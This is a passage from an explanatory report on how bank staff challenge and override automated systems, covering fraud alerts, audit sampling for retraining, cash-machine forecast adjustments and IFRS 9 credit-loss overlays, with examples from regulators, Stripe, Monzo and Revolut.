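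Resolution 587 of 18 September 2026 lets these customers challenge the mark and requires that they get a decision within seven days. According to *PixSim*, the resolution also makes the bank that added the mark responsible for it, and defines the mark as a well-founded suspicion of fraud. This gives an honest shopkeeper a specific claim to contest, though a small shop could still lose much of its trade during a week without Pix.

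The deadline will help customers less if they can't find out what they must disprove. A rule that the Banco Central do Brasil added in September 2025 lets each institution choose its own factors for assessing such suspicions and use public or private databases. A shopkeeper who unknowingly sold a phone to a thief might have a receipt that explains the payment, but would need to know which payment caused the mark. There appear to be no public figures yet on how many customers have challenged a mark or how many succeeded.

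### What staff may tell the customer

Staff are sometimes not allowed to explain a block. In Britain, a bank employee who reveals that someone has reported a customer for suspected money laundering can be committing a crime if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Other countries have similar bans on tipping off. If the bank suspects only that the customer is a scammer's victim, the customer needs an explanation, and staff can usually speak much more freely.

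A block can cost an innocent customer a great deal of money. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed several transfers for Jayesh Shah, a businessman living in Zimbabwe, while it reported its suspicions and waited for permission to pay. Shah said that the unexplained delays led the authorities there to freeze his assets, and he sued for more than US$300 million. In 2012 the High Court in London ruled for the bank, finding that its employees had genuinely been suspicious and that its contract with Shah allowed it to withhold information that might tip off a suspect.

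If staff give detailed reasons to everyone except suspected money launderers, the lack of a reason can itself tip off a launderer. Banks can avoid this by giving everyone the same vague wording, but then honest customers get letters like Bank of America's, which gave customers almost nothing they could respond to. A better approach is to prepare a few factual questions that staff can ask in every case, such as where the money came from or what it is for. Honest customers can answer these without knowing why the bank is asking.

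Fraudsters can also learn from explanations. If a bank tells a thief that it blocked a £5,100 payment but would have approved £4,900, the thief can try the smaller amount next. Both EU and British law can allow banks to withhold information where disclosure would harm crime prevention.

Keeping a simple rule secret gives a bank only limited protection. If software refuses every payment above a fixed limit between £0 and £10,000, a fraudster can find that limit to within £10 with ten test payments, each chosen to halve the remaining range. But each test risks exposing the account used, so the bank still has reason not to reveal the limit.

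A bank can usually disclose the disputed facts without disclosing the rule that led to the block. It can tell the tenant that it did not recognise the phone and needs proof of the tenancy, without revealing the score, the threshold or how much each fact counted. It should not pass on other customers' reports about the letting agent, which may contain personal data or be wrong. If the bank refuses the payment because of those reports, it could ask the agent to prove that the account is genuine, since the tenant may be unable to answer an accusation against someone else.

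## How overrides correct the model

Releasing a payment does not change the rule or model that stopped it. Somebody has to notice that operators keep overturning one kind of alert, find out why, and change what produces it.

A phone maker's update could cause the imaginary bank's software to treat updated phones as new devices. One rule might then produce 200 alerts a day instead of 20, and analysts would release nearly all of them. But the release rate would hardly reveal the fault. With the accuracy that *PixSim* assumes for scams, analysts refuse about 14 of every 200 ordinary alerts, a release rate of 93%. If all 200 payments were honest, they would still refuse about six by mistake, a release rate of 97%. A manager could attribute the difference to chance. The jump in volume is a clearer sign, and so are the reason codes if analysts choose "device record out of date" for 150 of the alerts.

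CBUAE's *Input and Output Overrides*, a standard from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires banks to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override often and by large amounts. Taken literally, this would apply to almost every fraud model, because most fraud alerts are false alarms. More useful here is the standard's requirement that developers and validators work out why staff overrode a model and whether a weakness in it was the cause. The cause may also lie with the staff. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, from a company that sells credit scores, suggests checking whether an underwriter who often overrides scores understands how they work.

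### Five ways to respond

A bank could divide authority like this. The times are rough estimates for a bank that has prepared.

| Response | Who can trigger it | Speed | What keeps running | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for one customer | The operator, within limits | Minutes | Every rule, for everyone else | A thief who takes over the account benefits too |
| Suspend one rule | The fraud manager on duty | Under an hour | The model and all other rules | Fraud that only this rule caught |
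| Move a threshold | The head of fraud, with the risk department's agreement | Hours | The model and all rules | Fraud or false positives among payments that score between the old and new thresholds |
| Return to an earlier model version | The model's owner, with an engineer | Hours | All rules, with scores from the older model | Types of fraud that appeared after the bank trained that version |
| Fall back to simple rules | A senior manager or an automatic switch | Minutes | Payments, with only hand-written rules to screen them | Many more false positives, or much more missed fraud |

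An exception should cover as little as possible, such as payments of up to £2,000 from one phone for 90 days. It helps only one customer, so the other 199 alerts will recur the next day.

Suspending the phone rule is the best immediate response to the faulty update. Monzo, a British app-based bank, designed its fraud system to make this easy, and InfoQ (2025) lists rapid deployment of new controls among the system's priorities. According to Monzo's *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, some controls estimate whether fraud is happening, others propose an action such as a warning or an investigation, and a final control chooses between the proposals. Engineers can update, replace or remove any control while the others keep running. With this design, a bank could stop the phone rule from holding payments but keep recording what it would have flagged, so staff can see when a repair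 has worked.

Monzo's engineers can also limit how often the software takes a particular action. Above that limit, the software stops taking the action and alerts an engineer. The limit could catch the phone rule's jump from 20 alerts to 200 before any manager had looked at the reason codes. But a wave of real fraud also causes a jump, and the limit would then remove a protection when customers needed it, so the engineer should have a fraud analyst to call.

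Raising the alert threshold would be a poor way to fix the phone rule, because it would also release payments that have nothing to do with phones. Raising it makes more sense when false positives have risen generally. Any temporary change should have an expiry date, because it can otherwise outlast its purpose, as Citigroup's loosened price control did.

A bank can return to an earlier model only if it has kept everything that produced that model's scores. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's review of banks, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), describes systems that store the code, data and trained parameters for this purpose. The bank also needs the old thresholds, since a score of 0.7 from the earlier model may mean a different chance of fraud than the same score from the current one.

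The Singapore review found that banks generally had fallback plans for important AI systems, using either another system or manual work, and tested them regularly. A few also had kill switches for their most critical systems. Falling back to manual work can easily overwhelm a fraud team. If the imaginary bank held every payment above £1,000 to a new payee, and these made up 1% of its payments, it would get 10,000 alerts a day, but its 17 analyst shifts can review only about 1,090. The bank should work out in advance what payment threshold would keep the queue manageable, and accept that frauds below it will get through.

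A permanent repair usually takes much longer. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020) reports that internal reviews of AI models at financial firms often took close to a year or more. A significant change recommended by one committee could restart the process, and the model stayed locked during review. Meanwhile, fraud tactics in person-to-person payments could change within days.

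Newer practice lets banks act faster. The Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is complete. It suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. The guidance does not cover simple rules with no statistical theory behind them, so the bank's own policies determine how staff may suspend one. Some of the banks in the Singapore review let fraud models update automatically, but only by retraining on newer data. This is fast, but a model can repeat its mistakes if the new data contain them.

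### Revolut's screening system

In 2018, Revolut, a payments company then applying to become a bank in several countries, withdrew a faulty new system that checked transfers for people and organisations under sanctions. The system had stopped many legitimate payments. According to Silicon Republic, Revolut disabled the automatic blocking from July to September and reviewed suspicious transfers after they had gone through.

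The chief executive, Nik Storonsky, gave a milder account. In a blog post quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Revolut Hits Rough Patch as CFO Resigns, Questions Arise Regarding Compliance*, he said the new system was imprecise and the company had temporarily gone back to its existing controls. In a statement in FinTech Futures' *Revolut rocked by compliance and culture criticisms*, he said Revolut had been introducing the new system alongside the old one. Both accounts could be true if the old controls checked some payments only after they had been sent.

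Revolut investigated after a whistleblower contacted the board. The Block's *Challenger bank Revolut accused of possible compliance violation, denies allegations* quotes a draft letter to the Financial Conduct Authority that called the decision to switch off the blocking "erroneous" and a failing of systems and controls. Revolut never sent the letter. PYMNTS's *Revolut's CFO Departs Amid AML Saga* reports that Storonsky maintained the company had met its legal requirements throughout.

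Sanctions screening is stricter than fraud screening because the law can forbid a payment even if the customer wants to make it. Revolut had good reason to withdraw a system that blocked so many honest customers, but reviewing a payment after it has gone through can't recover the money. If the new system had first run without blocking payments, staff could have found the false positives before they affected customers.

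### What the bank never finds out

A bank can try to improve its model by retraining it on analysts' decisions, with released payments labelled honest and refused ones fraudulent, but the analysts' mistakes then become errors in the training data. If the imaginary bank's analysts are as accurate as *PixSim* assumes for scams, each day's decisions would label 30 honest payments as fraudulent and 36 frauds as honest.

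If the bank waits for the true outcomes instead, it will mostly get them for released payments, which are fraudulent only about half as often as flagged payments overall. A model trained only on released payments would greatly underestimate the risk of the kinds of payment that analysts are good at refusing.

Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, illustrates how much information a card network can lose. Of 10,000 frauds in the example:

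- the network declines 4,000, so it never gets an outcome for them;
- nobody reports another 2,000, perhaps because the amounts are small;
- reports of 1,500 arrive too late for training;
- about 200 of the remaining 2,500 have the wrong label, for example because someone recorded a fraud as an ordinary dispute.

That leaves about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds, and fraud looks about a quarter as common as it is. These numbers are hypothetical, but Dhama proves that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the bias.

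Waiting longer helps with late reports. In one of Dhama's examples, half the labels arrive within 23 days and 90% within 77. A bank that waits for 90% trains its model on payments at least 11 weeks old, and fraudsters may have changed tactics by then. For instant payments, Dhama assumes that victims report only a fifth of frauds and that half the labels take more than 139 days to arrive.

### How retraining can confirm a mistake

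Suppose the model gives high scores to payments from recently replaced phones, and software automatically refuses all 2,000 of them each month, though only 2% are fraudulent. Refusing the 1,960 honest payments costs customers £90 each, or £176,400 in total. Releasing all 2,000 would let through 40 fraudulent payments of £2,000 each, or £80,000 in total. The bank should stop refusing these payments, but whether it finds this out depends on how it retrains the model.

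| How the bank treats refused payments | Payments in the training data | Frauds | Apparent fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every refusal as fraud | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Leaves refusals out | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Releases a random 5% and counts each one 20 times | 2,000 | about 40 | about 2% |

If the bank labels refused payments as fraud, training a new model on them will reinforce the old model's mistakes. If it leaves them out, the new model has to estimate their fraud risk from other payments, and that estimate can be too low when the old model was right to refuse them. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat said that the payments company Stripe trained a model on nine months of data, put it into use, and repeated the process a year later, but the new model was much worse. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but the main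 reason was that the old model had blocked the frauds the new one needed to learn from. An abstract for a Stripe talk, published by PyData, describes such models as starting to "forget" how to detect fraud.

### Letting some suspicious payments through

The last row of the table uses an audit sample, a random selection of cases that the bank checks to measure how often an automated action is wrong. Manapat gives a larger example, in which Stripe's system handles a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets a random 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20, so the system would have blocked about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Without the sample, Stripe would have seen only the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50.

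Staff can use the same sample to see what would happen if the bank raised its threshold from 50 to 70 after customers complained. They count the weighted frauds and honest payments that score between the two values. They can also test any number of new models on the sample without putting them into use.

The cost of an audit depends on whether the model is right. Releasing 100 of the imaginary bank's payments from replaced phones would let through about two frauds, costing £4,000, but would spare 98 honest customers a total of £8,820 of harm. If 60% of the payments were fraudulent, the same test would cost about £116,000 a month. Manapat therefore recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each released payment then counts $1/p$ times, where $p$ is the probability that it would be released. A single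 payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore counts 10,000 times, and such payments made Stripe's estimates jump whenever one entered or left the 90-day window.

The sample also has to treat linked payments as one case. If a thief tries the same card ten times, releasing one attempt at random reveals little about what the thief would have done without any blocks. Stripe solved this by releasing or blocking the whole session.

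Small samples can mislead too. Two frauds in 100 payments are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, a range too wide to show whether the rate is below the bank's 4.3% limit. Twelve frauds in 600 payments, after six months, would narrow the range to about 1% to 3.5%.

Insurers have a related problem, since they learn whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, but giving more suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. When a bank tests payments by letting them through, more suspicious ones need a lower chance of selection because they are more expensive to release.

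Statistical corrections can fill some of the gaps. Dhama's method gives extra weight to known outcomes for kinds of payment where the bank seldom learns the outcome, but it can't recover the fraud rate for a kind that the bank always declines. To estimate that rate, the bank needs to release at least a few of those payments at random or thoroughly investigate some of the ones it refuses.

For bank transfers, investigation will often be better than releasing suspicious payments at random as a test. A scam victim could lose their savings in such a test, so a bank that runs one should refund every loss in full. The coming EU duty to suspend suspicious payments also seems to rule out these tests. Staff could instead phone the customer and the payee about a random sample of refused payments. This is safer, but some deceived customers will insist that a fraudulent payment is genuine, and the bank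 will record it as genuine.

### When audits justify automation

Deng's framework, published in August 2026, uses random audits to decide whether software may act alone. A bank sets a limit $\alpha$ on the share of wrong decisions, such as 2% fraud among automatically approved payments. It then audits $n$ random payments from a score range and finds $k$ errors. Software may handle that range only if

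$$U(k,n,\delta)+L\,\bar g\le\alpha.$$

Here $U$ is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate in the audited payments, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that this estimate is too low. $L$ is the most that the bank assumes the error rate can rise per day, and $\bar g$ is the average age of the audits in days. Older audits therefore use up more of the limit. With $\hat p=k/n$, $U$ is the value of $p$ above $\hat p$ that solves

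$$n\left[\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{p}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\right]=\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

In one example from online purchases, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days contained 85 frauds, or 1.28%. With $L$ set to zero, the upper estimate of 1.906% was below the 2% limit, so the system could approve payments with scores up to 0.0373. That day it approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to staff, who also audited 308 of the approved payments, for a total of 798 reviews. Of the approved payments, 1.48% later proved fraudulent.

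This range narrowly passed the test, and would have failed if the bank had assumed that the fraud rate could rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

Deng proves that no test can guarantee today's error rate, however much past data the bank has, unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast the rate changes. For example, two banks could have identical records up to this morning, but at one of them a new kind of fraud has appeared overnight and every payment approved today is fraudulent, while at the other none are. Both banks have the same evidence and so make the same decision, which is disastrous at the first and right at the second.

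Deng found past data too sparse to set that limit usefully. In a stress test, a bank that assumed half the true rate of change wrongly authorised automation in up to 61% of trials. Assuming one and a half times the true rate nearly eliminated these errors, but cut the average chance of authorising a safe range from 29.5% to 1.2%.

Deng tested the framework on three public datasets. The main results assume no change over time, and the last column gives the results when the error rate is allowed to rise by 2.5% of the limit in each period.

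| Dataset | Period | Audit rate | Automated | Total reviews | Automated if risk may rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online purchases | Day | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| ULB-Worldline, card payments | Hour | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Elliptic++, Bitcoin transactions | Time step | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people audit some of the automated payments. Deng simulated these audits by revealing a random share of the known outcomes after a delay of three periods, which is three hours for the card payments. The results therefore don't show how quickly or accurately real analysts would audit payments.

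Auditing more payments can allow more automation and reduce people's work. For the online purchases, people reviewed 27.0% of payments when 5% were audited, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% cut the total to 23.2%. At 20% and 30%, the audits themselves took so much time that the total rose to 29.5% and 37.6%.

A large retail bank would need many audits to justify automatic approvals this way. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 approved payments is fraudulent, the imaginary bank would have to audit about 30,000 payments and find no fraud, even with no allowance for change. Spread over a month, that is about 1,000 audits a day, nearly as many as its daily alerts. Checking that no more than 5% of automatic refusals affect honest customers could take as few as 59 audits, if none found a mistake. But refusals may fail the test more often,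 since Deng's system could authorise automatic blocking only on the Bitcoin data.

When the evidence is too old or too sparse, Deng's system sends the affected payments to people. People had to review every card payment in at least 5% of the hours tested. The imaginary bank can't review a million payments a day, so it would instead need a fallback its analysts can handle, such as holding only the largest payments to new payees.

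## How staff challenge and adjust forecasts

When bank staff override a forecast, they change a number instead of choosing between yes and no. A cash planner can raise a forecast by 5% or by 50%, and can be partly right. Staff usually have time to check the facts and ask a colleague. But one adjustment to a forecast of credit losses can affect thousands of loans and the bank's reported profit, while a fraud analyst's mistake affects one payment.

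| | Fraud alert | Cash forecast | Credit-loss forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator changes | Whether one payment goes through | Expected withdrawals at a branch or machine | Expected losses on a group of loans |
| Time to decide | Seconds to days | Hours to days | Often weeks, before the bank closes its accounts |
| When the bank learns the outcome | When somebody complains, if anyone does | Within days | Over several years |
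| Cost of a mistake | A fraud, or a blocked customer | An empty machine, or idle cash | Too little set aside for losses, or misstated profit |

In both kinds of forecast, the operator's change is an overlay, a documented manual adjustment to what the model produced.

### A festival and a cash machine

Banks forecast withdrawals to order the right amount of cash for each branch and ATM. A model can learn from past withdrawals how demand regularly changes around weekends, paydays and public holidays. It will miss a local event that nobody has entered in its data.

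Suppose a model forecasts withdrawals of £100,000 from one cash machine over a weekend. The planner knows a music festival has moved to that weekend. Last year the festival raised withdrawals by about a quarter, and the organisers have sold more tickets this year. The planner proposes £130,000 and records the reason, the ticket figures and the original forecast. The bank might let a planner make a change of this size alone but require a supervisor's approval for changes above £50,000.

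The overlay should expire on Sunday night, or the bank will send too much cash the following weekend. Staff should also mark the festival in the data so that the model doesn't treat the extra withdrawals as part of an ordinary weekend.

Customers withdraw £120,000. The model's forecast was off by £20,000 and the planner's by £10,000, so the overlay halved the error even though the planner overestimated the festival's effect.

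The two errors also have different costs. At 5% interest, leaving £10,000 idle for three days costs about £4. A £20,000 shortfall turns away 200 people who each wanted £100. Let $s$ be the cost of each pound of unmet demand and $i$ the cost of each idle pound. The bank's costs are lowest if it loads enough cash to meet demand on a share

$$\frac{s}{s+i}$$

of occasions. If an unmet pound costs 1p and an idle one 0.04p, that share is about 96%. The bank should therefore load more than it expects customers to withdraw. But the planner should leave this reserve out of the forecast. If software adds a reserve when it turns the forecast into an order, a planner who has also raised the forecast to be safe counts the same risk twice.

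### Forecast value added

Forecast value added (FVA) is the reduction in error that one step of a forecasting process achieves. For $n$ adjustments, let $M_i$ be the model's forecast, $F_i$ the adjusted forecast and $A_i$ the actual result. Then

$$\text{FVA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(|A_i-M_i|-|A_i-F_i|\bigr).$$

For the festival, FVA is £20,000 − £10,000 = £10,000. A negative figure would mean the planner had made the forecast worse. The bank can test the model the same way, by comparing it with a crude forecast such as last weekend's withdrawals.

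One good result is weak evidence that a planner adjusts forecasts well. Raising a forecast from £100,000 to £130,000 reduces the error only if customers withdraw more than £115,000, the midpoint. Suppose withdrawals on festival weekends average £120,000 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £15,000. The change is then sensible and reduces the error by about £6,700 on average, but it still makes the forecast worse about 37% of the time. The bank would need about 75 such adjustments to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain was more than luck.

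A bank with hundreds of machines could collect that many within months. It has to count every adjustment, because planners will remember one that worked for a festival better than one that failed on a rainy weekend. It also has to save both the original and adjusted forecasts, which Credit2B did not do with its lenders' slider settings.

Empty machines can distort the results. If the bank had loaded exactly £100,000 for the festival, customers could not have withdrawn more, and the model's forecast would have looked perfect. The same problem can make a planner's cut to a forecast look more accurate than it was. A planner might cut a forecast from £100,000 to £80,000 when customers want £95,000. If the bank loads £80,000, the machine runs out, recorded withdrawals total £80,000, and the cut looks exactly right. The bank should therefore flag any period when a machine ran out, and either estimate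 the unmet demand or leave that period out of the comparison.

### What adjustments do to accuracy

Most of the evidence comes from outside banking. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts of product demand at four companies. Staff adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Lowering forecasts worked better than raising them, because the increases were often too optimistic.

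The difference in size makes sense if people need a specific reason, such as a sales promotion, before they make a large change. They may make a 3% change only because the number looks low.

A larger study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), had less encouraging results. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that adjustments improved results for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, while cuts usually helped, especially large ones. The researchers saw little sign that staff made good use of information the software lacked, and staff often seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias made them more accurate.

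No published study appears to measure how cash planners' adjustments affect forecast accuracy. The nearest recent evidence from banking is the 2026 study of Chinese loan officers, whose changes raised estimated profit on average but reduced it on many individual loans. Cash planners have no sales targets to make them optimistic, but they may raise forecasts because people are more likely to complain about an empty machine than to notice a full one.

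A bank can look for these patterns in its own records. Here is an invented year of 100 adjustments by one planner:

| Type of adjustment | Number | Average FVA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large increase | 15 | +£3,000 | +£45,000 |
| Large cut | 10 | +£12,000 | +£120,000 |
| Small increase | 50 | −£1,500 | −£75,000 |
| Small cut | 25 | +£400 | +£10,000 |
| All | 100 | +£1,000 | +£100,000 |

Half of the planner's adjustments did harm on average, although the overall average looks respectable. Without the small increases, the total gain would have been £175,000, and the planner would have had more time to look into unusual events. Before praising the large cuts, the bank should check whether any of those machines ran out of cash.

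Banning small changes could backfire, though. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm. People were much more likely to use it if they could modify its forecasts, and they predicted better as a result. How far they could change the forecasts made little difference, so they seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it. People who rejected the algorithm in these experiments relied on their own judgment instead. A planner who must start from the bank's forecast has less opportunity to do that, so a bank probably gains less from allowing small changes than the experiments suggest.

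Because a forecast is a number, the bank can also average the model's figure with the planner's. In a study of catalogue sales and coupon use, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found that an equal mix of a model's forecast and a manager's beat either alone. For the festival, the average is £115,000, which is only £5,000 too low. Averaging works well when the two forecasts have different faults, but badly when the planner has a decisive fact, such as the machine being closed for repairs.

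### From a loss model to an overlay

IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires banks to set money aside for loan losses before borrowers default. For a group of similar loans, a basic version of the calculation is

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{PD}\times\text{LGD}\times\text{EAD},$$

where PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the money the bank loses if a borrower defaults, and EAD is the amount owed at that point. For a loan in Stage 1, the bank counts losses from defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. If the risk has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank counts losses over its whole remaining life. Loans already in serious trouble are in Stage 3.

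Suppose the imaginary bank has lent £500 million to businesses, with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 40%. The model's expected loss is £4 million. A foreign government then announces a tariff unlike anything in the model's data. Exporters owe £100 million of the total, and credit staff estimate that their PD will rise to 12%. The other firms may gain customers at home, and their PD falls to 1.5%.

| | Loans | New PD | Expected loss |
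|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | £100 million | 12% | £4.8 million |
| Other firms | £400 million | 1.5% | £2.4 million |
| Total | £500 million | 3.6% | £7.2 million |

The staff propose an overlay of £3.2 million. A model based on national income might have produced no change, since some firms' gains could offset others' losses. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) criticises banks for capturing new risks only through general economic forecasts. Depending on the risk, between 12% and 21% of the 51 banks it compared relied mainly on older models that do this.

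The overlay is still too small if the exporters' risk has risen enough to put their loans in Stage 2. If 30% of them will default over the remaining life of the loans, their expected loss is £12 million, the total is £14.4 million, and the overlay should be £10.4 million. Only 49% of the banks let overlays or similar adjustments affect a loan's stage, at least in part. The rest set aside more money for a risk but ignored it when deciding which loans had become riskier.

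This mistake is easier to make when staff add a lump sum to the total, a common practice that the ECB wants banks to stop. If staff instead change the probability of default for exporters, they can see which loans the overlay applies to and decide whether to move them to Stage 2.

Evidence for an overlay can be fairly simple. Staff could recalculate borrowers' credit ratings assuming lower export sales, or estimate how much a further fall in property prices would reduce the value of collateral. About a third of the banks still lacked a sound way of gathering such information and relied too heavily on subjective judgment.

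### Approval, expiry and review

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* covers how British banks must handle an overlay from proposal to removal. It uses the term post-model adjustment for overlays and any other change to a model's output that makes up for risks the model misses. For important models or portfolios, senior management must support the adjustment, and a person or body with enough authority, such as a risk or audit committee, must approve it.

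The committee should see both the model's result and the result after the overlay, which in the example are £4 million and £14.4 million. An independent reviewer then checks the data, the reasoning and whether the result is plausible, and examines larger adjustments more closely. As with a second approval of a payment, this review is worth little if the reviewer just trusts the person who proposed the change.

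The bank must also write down how it will calculate the adjustment and when the adjustment will be reduced or removed. An overlay for a festival can end on a set date, but a tariff could last for years, so its overlay needs a condition for reducing or removing it. Suppose some exporters miss payments and the model's estimate rises from £4 million to £9 million. If staff still expect total losses of £14.4 million, the overlay should fall from £10.4 million to £5.4 million so that the bank doesn't count the same losses twice.

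The PRA's *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (2025) reports that banks in Britain had generally reduced adjustments for borrowers who might struggle with higher costs or refinancing. In retail lending, for example, many borrowers had by then already felt the shock to their incomes.

The PRA also wants banks to monitor accuracy before and after adjustments, which is the comparison behind FVA. But FVA is much harder to use for credit losses, because an overlay on 10,000 loans counts as one judgment and a bank may make only a handful a year. At that rate, collecting 75 comparable overlays would take more than a decade.

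FVA can even count against a correct overlay. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a trade war will cost a bank £50 million, and its model ignores the risk. The expected loss is £10 million, so that is the right overlay. If there is no trade war, the overlay increases the error by £10 million, and if there is one, the overlay reduces the error by £10 million. Average FVA is therefore

$$0.8\times(-10)+0.2\times10=-6,$$

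or minus £6 million, because absolute errors favour the most likely outcome over the average one. Squared errors avoid this problem. In units of £1 million squared, the overlay adds 100 to the squared error without a trade war and removes 900 with one, for an average gain of 100. But the bank would need many such risks to see that average in its results. Until then, supervisors have to judge overlays largely by the quality of the evidence and the review.

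Many banks have weak procedures for challenging and adjusting forecasts. At 44% of the banks in the ECB's review, tasks were not clearly divided, and finance and business staff had little or no part in the process. Risk departments at these banks did most of the work with few checks. The ECB rated governance and control satisfactory at only 30 banks.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued the guidance in force in December 2026. It replaced their 2011 guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. US banks forecast credit losses under a different accounting standard, but the guidance covers statistical models generally. If a model stops performing as expected, a bank may need to add an overlay, adjust the model or rebuild it. When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, comparing its output with actual results helps to test that judgment. The agencies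 also want "effective challenge" from independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed.

The guidance is not binding, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as more principles-based than the version it replaced.

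The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026) has published a separate framework for its examiners to use for these, which Newsroom America reported on 4 November. An ordinary credit loss model therefore falls under the April guidance, but examiners would use the newer framework if an AI agent proposed or made the overlays.

### Weak models and smooth profits

At the end of 2023, overlays made up roughly a quarter of what banks supervised by the ECB had set aside for loans in Stages 1 and 2. The share had not visibly fallen since the pandemic.

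Critics suspect that overlays let banks put off repairing bad models. An overlay can account for recent news, such as a tariff announced last month, but a bank that adds one every year because its mortgage model ignores interest rates should probably change the model. The PRA expects banks to investigate whether repeated or large adjustments point to a faulty design, and to limit how long an adjustment can last before it triggers a repair. More British banks now use interest rates as a main input in new models of retail lending, although they have made less progress with corporate loans.

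Overlays are justified when a bank faces a new risk, such as a new tariff, because no statistical method can estimate its effect from data that contain nothing like it. The ECB considers an overlay based on sound methods the best answer in such cases. Forcing the new risk into a model with too little data damages the model, and ignoring the risk is the worst option because the bank then underestimates its losses. The PRA takes a similar view, and its *PS6/23* (2023) acknowledges adjustments as an important tool for managing risk.

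Some British banks defined the range of economic conditions in which each new model should work, then checked whether current and forecast conditions fell inside it. A model trained on years of low inflation would fail this check when inflation reached 10%, and staff would know to consider an overlay before losses appeared. Other banks had no such check and no plan to introduce one.

The accusation that banks use overlays to smooth profits is more serious. Suppose a bank earns £120 million before loan losses in one year and £80 million in the next, and its model produces a £10 million loan-loss charge each year. Without an overlay, it would report profits of £110 million and £70 million. If it adds a £20 million overlay in the good year and releases it in the bad one, it reports £90 million both times, and investors can't see that its business has weakened.

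The ECB found that, at the end of 2023, banks with higher profits before loan losses, relative to their lending, had also set aside more through overlays. Their models' output showed no such link. The ECB takes this as a sign that banks used overlays to manage their earnings.

That evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. It compares different banks at one date, while smoothing happens within a single bank over time. Banks that charge high interest to risky borrowers may earn more and also face more of the new risks that models miss. That would produce the same pattern without manipulation, although one might then expect the models to pick up some of the extra risk too.

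Abolishing overlays would remove one way to smooth profits but leave banks unprepared for new risks. Banks also have a reason to make too few overlays. The ECB points out that looking harder for possible losses usually means setting more money aside, which lowers reported profit. Banks that did not link their overlays to loan stages had set aside less on average.

Smoothing is harder when the committee agrees in advance on the conditions for releasing an overlay. If it decides in a good year to keep the tariff overlay until the tariff ends or the losses appear in the model's output, managers who want to release it early in a bad year have to explain what has changed.
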